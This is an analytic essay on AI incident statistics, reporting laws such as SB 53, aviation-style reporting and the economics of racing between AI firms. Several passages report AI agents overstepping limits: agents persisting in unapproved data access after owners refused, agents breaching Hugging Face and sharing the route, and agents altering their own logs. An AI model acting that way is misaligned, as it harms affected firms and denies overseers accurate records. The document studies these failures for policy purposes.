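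Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes a case outside testing, at the security company NewCore. Two agents made by xAI tried 31 times over five days to reach company data without their owners' approval. NewCore's own gateway, which handles such requests, blocked every attempt. One owner had turned down an agent's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and the agent resumed its attempts the next morning. xAI attributed the requests to a background feature that it had built and left on by default, so the product's design was at least partly to blame. NewCore has an interest in publicising what its gateway can stop.

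AI companies can also be victims of AI incidents. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software.

### What the incident databases count

Public counts of AI incidents have also risen. Stanford University's annual AI Index, which uses the public AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The OECD's monitor, which collects news stories automatically, finds several hundred incidents and hazards a month. The totals differ so much mainly because the OECD's software and the database's editors choose cases differently.

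CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the few independent databases of AI incidents rely primarily on news and other public reports. A mistake by a famous chatbot is therefore more likely to appear than the same mistake by an obscure one. The AI Incident Database concentrates on tangible harm from systems already in use, so a near-miss inside a firm's test environment would probably not appear unless the firm announced it. The databases include many deepfakes and frauds, most of them far too small to be serious incidents.

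*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own definition covers both events that caused harm and near-misses that could have. If a database of harmful events were expanded to fit this definition, its incident count would jump even if neither kind of event had become more common.

To see what a rising count means for risk, it helps to break it into three parts:

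reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of incidents reported

The number of reported AI incidents is public, but total use, the failure rate and the share of failures that get reported are not. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between the end of 2024 and October 2025. If total use of AI doubled from 2024 to 2025, the 55% rise in reported incidents is compatible with very different changes in the failure rate, depending on how the share of failures reported changed.

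| Share of incidents reported | Implied change in failure rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | down 22% |
| Up by half, because journalists pay more attention | down 48% |
| Halved, because more incidents happen inside firms | up 55% |

Press attention has surely grown, which supports the second row. But firms have started running far more agents internally, where journalists can't see them, which supports the third. Nobody publishes figures for incidents per use over time that would settle the question.

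The UK's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, one of the few public results with a known number of attempts. The agents overstepped in about 8% of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 14%. This rate covers one set of tests at one time, so to show a trend, AISI would need to repeat the same tests on older and newer models, as it did for Astra and Sol.

### Whether the record shows risk growing with scale

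The incidents are good evidence that agents from several firms can now do harmful things nobody asked for, and that a leading firm can fail to notice such behavior for days. It is hard to estimate the yearly chance of a serious event from them, because none of the cases described here is known to have reached the threshold for one.

Suppose five AI firms each went two years without a serious event, for a total of ten firm-years. If every firm-year carried the same independent chance of a serious event, this record would rule out only chances above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ten firm-years would pass without a serious event 99% of the time if the chance were 0.1%, and 90% of the time if it were 1%. The risk could therefore have risen tenfold, and no one could tell from the lack of serious events.

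Smaller incidents are more common, so they can provide more evidence, especially about capability. According to Arnold and Llerena, there is no known case before the Hugging Face attack in which unreleased systems carried out such an attack on their own. OpenAI reported that unintended communication between its agents rose sharply during training. This danger seems to grow with capability, although training may have changed the agents' habits as well as their skill.

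However, the tests changed along with the models. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computation to spend on a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the hardest 22% of the test. An older model might have behaved just as badly, though less competently, under the same conditions, but nobody has published that comparison for this breach.

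The record contains much less evidence about exposure through customers, because most of the 2026 cases happened before or outside commercial use. But the number of agents in a single test mattered in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents could share what they found. One agent worked out how to get at Hugging Face's data, and within hours hundreds of others were doing the same.

When agents can share what they find, the expected number of failures can grow faster than the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a forbidden system. If 100 agents work in isolation, an average of 0.1 will get in. If they can communicate, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one finds a way in, and all 100 can then use it, so the average rises to 9.5. With 200 agents, it is about 36, nearly four times as high. Halving each agent's chance of finding a way in would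 still leave the average twice as high as with 100 agents, so the ordinary break-even condition is too lenient for agents that pool their discoveries.

The number of failures depends on what is counted. The breach can be counted as one incident, as 700 agents misbehaving, or as a single common-cause failure in which OpenAI left the agents a way to communicate. The cases at Meta and Google may also be less independent than they look. If the testing partner's set-up was at fault in both, they are evidence more about one contractor than about two AI firms.

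The events of July 17 suggest that organisational scale may have contributed. OpenAI's staff were asking Hugging Face about a break-in that OpenAI's own agents had committed, which is the sort of failure Perrow's followers would expect in a large and complex firm. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that a culture of putting growth ahead of safety was to blame. But a small firm with one overworked security engineer might have taken even longer to notice. METR and Redwood might have helped to settle whether OpenAI's size was a factor, but they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated.

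The tests also did not reflect normal conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the breach makes customers' use look more dangerous than it is. But OpenAI chose to run its most capable model without those guardrails, and it will have reason to do so again, because guardrails can hide the dangerous abilities that a test is meant to measure. The incident therefore shows a risk of internal use, which Anthropic already considers the more likely source of a catastrophe.

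The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that similar losses of control could easily happen in financial markets, Hindustan Times reports. Damage there might reach $1 billion much sooner than at a company that stores datasets. Nobody knows what fraction of control incidents would cause damage that large. The cases so far don't provide an estimate because they mostly involved small targets or stopped early.

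### Why California's reporting law did not apply

Better reporting could fill some of these gaps. It could also be a safeguard itself, if other firms learned from each failure before repeating it. California's SB 53 already gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the hijacked German website.

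The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. Since nobody was hurt, only the fourth could apply, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena break this into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
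3. It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

They thought the second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and not deception. They were unsure about the first, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood's finding that agents altered their own logs strengthens the case considerably, but it came out 16 days after the hearing. Even with that finding, a lawyer could argue that the agents were deceiving an automated scorer rather than OpenAI.

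The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a breach that does little financial harm falls far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Arnold and Llerena point out that this condition is circular. A firm must report an incident only if it shows a higher risk, but the firm often cannot tell whether it does until someone has investigated.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws have the same gap. All three laws also require incident reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. A report on the Hugging Face breach could have met that standard without explaining how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had or how long OpenAI took to notice.

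The Office of Emergency Services defends SB 53's narrow scope. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A small state office could struggle to handle hundreds of reports about minor incidents, such as an agent opening the wrong file. Arnold and Llerena reply that when a report takes a firm so little work, the law can require more of them and keep its narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let firms send a brief notice first and the details after containing the problem, and report less urgent cases periodically.

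State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

The threshold will also affect official statistics. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to report on these incidents to lawmakers and the governor, starting in 2027. If firms and officials keep reading the law as they did in August, the report could list no control incidents for a year in which the state says one firm had more than 80. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

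An AI incident can still reach a regulator under an older law. Townsend (2026) reports in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and accessed personal data. Data protection law applies because personal data was involved, so nobody has to decide first whether a model was deceptive.

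### Investigation after the report

OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face breach. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. A regulator may therefore learn of an incident while rival firms keep making the same mistake.

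GovAI proposes requiring firms to report near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The email scripts that OpenAI's agent never ran are a near-miss, and the Hugging Face breach is an incident of the kind GovAI describes. GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data, which matters when agents can tamper with their own logs. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the firm that runs it. The public did not learn whose agents had attacked Hugging Face until five days after the company announced the breach.

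GovAI recommends a mandatory independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, including near-misses. The inquiry by METR and Redwood shows why a voluntary investigation may fall short. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, which METR praised as an excellent precedent. But the inquiry covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why OpenAI's staff failed to stop them.

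GovAI's seven headline recommendations do not include having firms report how many agent runs they made. Without that number, even with more incident reports, no one could tell whether the failure rate was rising or falling. Firms could give a regulator this number confidentially, and the regulator could publish the combined failure rate for the whole industry.

### What aviation reporting achieves

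At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would first agree on common categories and on what information to share, then explore ways to exchange it securely. They would look for practical difficulties before considering a wider scheme.

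Wong noted that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into failures and near-misses. This point may be the most useful part of the proposal, because Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, and NewCore noticed the Grok agents through its own gateway.

The aviation industry learned the value of sharing near-misses from a fatal crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and the controller understood a landing clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

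The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly because of that crash. Pilots, controllers and others send it roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA runs the system, removes names from the reports and issues alerts about hazards. The aviation regulator is not told who filed a report, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

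The system is good at finding hazards but cannot measure how common they are, because reporting is voluntary. NASA therefore warns against treating the number of reports as a rate. Barnett's figures for deaths per boarding come from crashes, which are almost impossible to hide, and from airlines' passenger counts. An AI scheme would need a voluntary channel to discover new kinds of failure and a mandatory one to track the risk, with a clear threshold for reporting and a measure of how much AI is used. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends a similar combination, with a further channel for members of the public.

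It is hard to say how much of aviation's improvement came from reporting, since engines, navigation and training also improved over the same decades. Lessons also pass more easily between airlines than between AI firms. A dangerous hill on the approach to an airport is the same for every airline, while AI firms have different models and sandboxes and replace their models quickly. But the 2026 cases suggest that AI firms share some hazards, such as badly configured tests and impossible tasks. AI firms can also keep a full transcript of what an agent did, which is more than a flight recorder provides.

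### Why firms hold back

A firm that reports an incident gives evidence to anyone who might sue it. California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and other firms have surely noticed. The National Law Review advises companies to treat their records of safeguards, monitoring and testing as future litigation exhibits, which might lead a cautious lawyer to recommend writing fewer of them.

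Companies that volunteer information may look more dangerous than less cooperative ones, and Arnold and Llerena warn that they will face greater scrutiny. A badly designed reporting requirement can make this worse. If a firm must report only what its risk assessments uncover, and nothing requires those assessments to be thorough, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

Firms sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how agents broke into a system could help the next attacker, and a report may reveal how a firm trains its models. Responsibility can also be unclear. The National Law Review notes that it is divided when one company develops a system, another tests it and a third deploys it. Each might assume that another will report the incident, which could easily happen when two AI firms share a testing partner.

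AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how this works in practice unclear. The Forum accepts in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that timely information has to reach people who can act on it. The agreement may well have helped its members, but outsiders cannot check whether it has.

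OpenAI's disclosure framework is more open. The November report about the email scripts described an event that had harmed nobody, and a firm that cared only about its reputation would not have published it. Still, OpenAI chooses what to publish, and the gap between its public disclosures and the number in California's complaint is a reason not to rely on OpenAI to decide what the public learns.

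Policymakers could also make reporting less risky for firms. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which would protect firms that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes similar protection from liability arising from taking part. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as they report in good faith.

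A safe harbour would go too far if it protected firms from liability for the breaches they reported. Hugging Face would bear the cost of OpenAI's mistake, and OpenAI would have less reason to prevent the next one. Aviation's rule suggests a narrower safe harbour, in which the state waives some penalties for honest mistakes but victims can still sue. Firms would still have some reason not to report the incidents that hurt other people most, so a voluntary scheme is not enough for those.

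## Why a firm acting alone may do too little

A firm that stays quiet about an incident because the damage fell on someone else is considering only its own losses. It may do the same when deciding how much to spend on prevention. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would have no reason to underspend, even if its risk grew every year.

Suppose a serious event would cost $10 billion, and a firm has a 1% chance of causing one this year. A better monitoring system would halve that chance, reducing the expected damage by $50 million. A firm that expected to pay for all the damage would spend up to $50 million on the system, but a firm that expected to pay for only 40% would spend up to $20 million. The second firm would turn down a system costing $30 million, even though the system would reduce the expected damage by more than it cost.

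Suppose growth doubles the chance of an event to 2%, so halving that chance is worth $100 million. The first firm rightly raises its limit to $100 million. The second raises its limit to $40 million and buys the system it had turned down. Growth can therefore push even a badly motivated firm to take more care. But the second firm now turns down worthwhile safeguards that cost between $40 million and $100 million, whereas before growth it turned down those that cost between $20 million and $50 million.

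In general, a firm looking only to its own interest buys a safeguard when

cost < share of the harm it bears × cut in the chance of an event × size of the harm

Growth affects the last two terms, but only the first gives a reason for anyone else to step in. The formula also assumes that the firm's own safeguards determine whether the harm happens, which isn't true of harm that starts at a competitor.

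### Harm to other firms

Most of the harm from a serious incident would probably fall on the public, but some would fall on the rest of the industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this for American chemical companies. They tracked share prices for five days after each of 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 that injured or killed someone. The firm responsible lost about 1% of its market value on average.

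Before 1985, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. In December 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Over the next five years, other companies' average loss per accident was about 1.1%, roughly the same percentage as the firm at fault lost. At that rate, in an industry of five equal firms, the other four together would lose about four times as much as the firm that had the accident, and that firm has no financial reason to take their losses into account.

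Firms that share a reputation have a reason to police one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to do this, and its founding chairman described each licensed operator as "a hostage of each other licensee". The chemical industry responded to the Bhopal disaster with Responsible Care, a set of rules that its main trade association made a condition of membership from 1990. Barnett and King found that the losses other firms suffered from one firm's accident then became negligible.

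The public may have gained little from this apparent success for collective safeguards. Earlier studies had found that members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than other firms. Barnett and King think the scheme worked mainly by informing people, for example through plant tours for local residents and quick explanations after an accident. An industry can repair its shared reputation this way without having fewer accidents.

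They also found that members got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did. A company could therefore stay out, save the cost and still benefit. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this free-riding problem among the obstacles to voluntary schemes.

AI firms seem to think they share a reputation too. KSAT reports that Anthropic told investors "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could hurt its business by bringing public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm. NDTV, citing Axios, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms have privately discussed how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophe such as a cyberattack on banks or the power grid. OpenAI said it uses exercises to prepare for various situations and does not treat any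 of them as inevitable.

According to the same report, the companies also want to influence the laws that might follow such an event. Planning for the backlash is sensible, but it does more to protect the industry than the people who would lose electricity.

### More firms, more chances

The formula for repeated use also applies to firms. If N independent firms each have a yearly chance p of causing a serious event, the chance that at least one causes such an event in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The figures below are invented.

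| Firms and their yearly chances | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| Five firms at 2% | 9.6% |
| One of the five becomes perfectly safe | 7.8% |
| All five halve their risk to 1% | 4.9% |
| Four firms at 1%, one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Ten firms at 2% | 18.3% |

When every firm halves its risk, the public gains more than twice as much as when one firm eliminates its risk. If one firm is much more careless than the others, the careful firms can do little to lower the total risk. Even if the four firms with a 1% risk eliminated it, the public would still face the fifth firm's 10%. This favours a minimum standard that the most careless firm must meet over further effort by firms that are already careful.

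The figure in the last row depends on what the newcomers do. If they bring new use and new models, the risk nearly doubles. If ten firms divide the work that five used to do, each might have a 1% chance of a serious incident, and the total risk would stay at about 9.6%. A newcomer also adds less risk if its models share weaknesses with the others.

None of this is a reason for a firm to do less. Removing 1.8 percentage points of risk benefits the public equally whether the rest of the industry is safe or reckless. Restraint is harder to justify if the careful firm loses its position as a result, or if rivals respond by going faster.

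### Racing for the lead

Suppose two firms are competing for a market worth $100 billion, and each can spend three months on extra testing or skip it. A disaster would destroy the market for both. If both test or both skip, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips, it wins 80% of the time.

| | Chance of disaster | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 2% | $49 billion each |
| One skips | 6% | $75 billion for the firm that skips, $19 billion for the other |
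| Both skip | 10% | $45 billion each |

Each firm does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. So both skip, and each ends up $4 billion worse off than if both had tested. Both would gain from a common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every firm.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave an early formal account of this mechanism in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each developer makes a single decision about safety, and the more it values being first, the more safety it may sacrifice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises their argument as saying that competition will inevitably wear down safety standards. "Inevitably" is too strong for the example above. If one firm skipped testing and that raised the chance of disaster to 50%, it could expect only $40 billion, compared with $49 billion if both firms tested.

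*Strategic Preemption* argues that the prospect of a larger catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. A firm that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway faces the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. This argument depends heavily on the rival not reacting to what the firm does.

### What a common rule adds in Gan's model

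Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines three firms going through a "takeoff" period. It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. The danger in any month is

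hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

*State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability, and it accumulates every month, even during a pause. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it stops when progress stops. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both. In the baseline, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

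Gan then asks how large a cut in total hazard would persuade the firms to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A firm deciding alone bears the same delay but slows only its own models, which produce a third of the hazard, so it needs a cut three times as large, or 0.75 points. Gan calls this the *hazard externality*.

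Competition for commercial leadership adds far more to a firm's reluctance to delay. A firm a year ahead of two rivals wins the main prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. With this advantage included, a firm will accept a month of delay only if it cuts total hazard by at least 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
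|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for leadership | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the third row is close to a halt, though capability still advances because each firm's computing power keeps doubling every six months. It is easier to imagine a government imposing a delay of up to a year, but such a delay achieves much less.

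One firm's restraint also achieves much less than restraint by all three. If one firm cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the rivals slow down a little instead of speeding up to take advantage, although Gan notes that they could speed up if the prize were smaller. The 27% also partly reflects the high initial risk. When catastrophe is already likely, removing a large part of the hazard lowers the probability by less. Measured by the reduction in hazard, the single firm achieves about 40% of what the common rule does.

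Gan's model also suggests that sharing discoveries could be as effective as a speed limit. If every firm published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace a common limit would set. In practice, firms publish late and leave things out. Their research would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan does not model.

### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for firms to race this hard, but it cannot show that they will.

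Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to explain racing in the model, even without a contest.

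In the baseline model, each firm contributes the industry's hazard divided by the number of firms, so adding a firm at the same speed adds no danger. More firms still raise the risk, because each races harder when it has more rivals to beat and less of the danger comes from its own models. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two firms, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. When Gan instead gave each firm a fixed hazard of its own, total risk still rose with the number of firms in every case he calculated, although each firm might race less hard.

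Slowing down can also increase the risk. Suppose the only danger is a state hazard of 1% a month and nobody learns anything about safety. An 18-month takeoff then has a 16% chance of catastrophe, and a 69-month one has a 50% chance. A delay helps in Gan's baseline only because safety research advances during that time. Without that learning, racing firms would not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require it.

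The model also counts danger only until the takeoff ends, which makes finishing quickly look safer than it would if the danger continued. Gan's common rule maximises the firms' joint profits and leaves out losses to everyone else. A rule that counted those losses would presumably allow more delay, as long as delay reduced the danger.

### When restraint can hold without a rule

In Gan's model, each firm chooses one level of research for the whole period, so it cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish one for speeding up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In this model, safety advances at a steady pace, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

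When the risk is low, both firms race because the extra profit outweighs the danger. When it is high, a race between them is no longer stable, and both can develop at a safe pace without any outside rule. In between, they can settle into either racing or the safe pace. Both would rather go slowly together, but neither can bring that about alone.

Changing the chances of disaster in the two-firm testing example gives the same pattern:

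| Risk | Chance of disaster if one firm skips testing | If both skip | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 10% | Both skip |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | Both test, or both skip |
| High | 50% | 90% | Both test |

In the middle row, if its rival tests, a firm gets $49 billion by testing and $40 billion by skipping. If its rival skips, it gets $10 billion by testing and $20 billion by skipping. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible agreement might be enough to get both to test.

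Fudenberg and Koh give exact boundaries between these cases. Let g be the speed of safety progress, where 1 is a firm's top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Both firms racing is the only stable pattern when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and is not stable when the hazard is above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, so safety research can make restraint easier to sustain as well as make models safer.

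Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can build up capability internally before its rival sees it gains a larger lead by breaking an agreement. In part of the middle range, firms can sustain the slower pace only if they deploy their models soon after developing them. AI firms already use new models internally before releasing them, so they would need some way to see one another's progress.

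Trust between firms also matters. An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that only developing the technology is dangerous, so stopping removes all future risk. Even then, if each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational, they race until disaster is certain.

These results weaken the claim that competition always keeps firms from showing restraint. But the firms in both models care only about their own profits, so they might not slow down even when the risk is far too high for the public.

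### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has rewritten its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), around this problem. The third version of this voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk took effect in February, and the company had revised it several times by July. The previous version committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

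The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do on its own is widest for models that could replace a firm's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. On its own, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal development and published risk reports with outside review, but it does not promise that these will be enough.

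Anthropic also made pledges for these highly capable models that depend on its rivals:

| Situation | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, delaying as needed |

Neither pledge covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation in the racing models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it. If it went ahead because rivals were creating similar risks anyway, it would have to publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

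Critics saw the change as a retreat. Semafor's headline in February was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer's was *The end of voluntary pauses*. Every frontier firm could reason as Anthropic does, and each would then wait for the others. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether a rival's safeguards are strong, and it has a commercial interest in the answers.

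Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Gan's model does not support this, since the risk falls by 18 points when one firm nearly halts. But Gan treats the firms as identical and holds their safety effort fixed, so his model leaves out the loss Anthropic is worried about. Anthropic also says the situation has not yet arisen and gives no estimate of how much harm a pause would do.

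Conditional pledges may still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm that pledges to slow down if its rival does can help both reach the outcome they prefer. This works only if the rival makes a similar pledge and each can check on the other. Anthropic's pledge to match strong competitors requires "strong evidence" about their safeguards, which Anthropic may not be able to get while those competitors keep their internal models secret.

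### What already disciplines firms

The case against collective safeguards is that ordinary pressures may already be strong enough. Courts can make a firm pay damages, customers can leave, and investors can sell. For an AI firm worth $500 billion, Barnett and King's 1% average loss would be $5 billion, five times the $1 billion in damage that makes an event serious under the definition used here. A firm expecting that loss would have plenty of reason to prevent such an accident.

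The same market pressure would be far too weak for a $100 billion catastrophe, at least if the firm's loss stayed near 1% of its value. Chemical companies lost a further 2.6% of their value when an accident killed an employee, so worse accidents do lead to larger losses. But larger companies lost a smaller percentage of their value, so the $5 billion estimate of the firm's loss may be too high. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage is more than the firm could pay.

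Customers give AI firms another reason to be careful. KSAT notes that Anthropic courts businesses by emphasising safety, and a company can switch suppliers if an agent deletes its database. This pressure is weaker when the victim is not a customer. Hugging Face could not have avoided its July breach by choosing a different AI supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms also have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

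Firms have nonetheless held models back without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are good evidence that private incentives or the firms' own values can produce restraint, though they don't show whether the restraint was enough.

The evidence that firms do too little is also indirect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority, and treats this as a sign of underinvestment. But that is an opinion about the field's priorities, and nobody has compared what an AI firm spends on safety with the harm that more spending would prevent.

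A leading firm might also raise industry standards without any rule. Anthropic hopes to do this by example, and it has pledged to make a significant effort to match any competitor's much better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. When its chief executive called in September for slower frontier development, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these measures work in the long run. Firms are most likely to copy a safeguard that is cheap or that customers can see. They have much less reason to copy a costly delay, especially if the firm that delayed fell behind its competitors.

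## Common standards, outside inspection and limits on pace

Two American industries have tried to get competing firms to adopt costly safeguards, each after an accident at one company hurt the whole industry. The nuclear operators enforced their common rules, while the chemical companies mostly relied on members' promises to follow theirs.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece by Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath. In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a reactor joined.

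*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO worked. Every year or two, INPO sent a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team included experienced staff from other utilities, who watched people work, questioned them and compared what they saw with INPO's standards. INPO gave its findings to the plant's managers in confidence and later checked whether they had fixed the problems. It also graded each plant and showed the grades to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant ranked near the bottom had to face colleagues who knew that an accident at that plant could ruin them too.

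Embarrassment alone did not always make a utility improve. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for years about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management in a letter to its leaders, and the two top executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism probably carried more weight once the government had shown that it would close a plant. A utility that left INPO would also have put its insurance at risk.

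Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator joined INPO, there were no non-members to compare them with. INPO's teams and the government's inspectors also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure.

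### Chemical companies without sanctions

Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, promised to follow detailed codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress, and in the early years the trade association did not require outside inspection or expel firms that fell behind.

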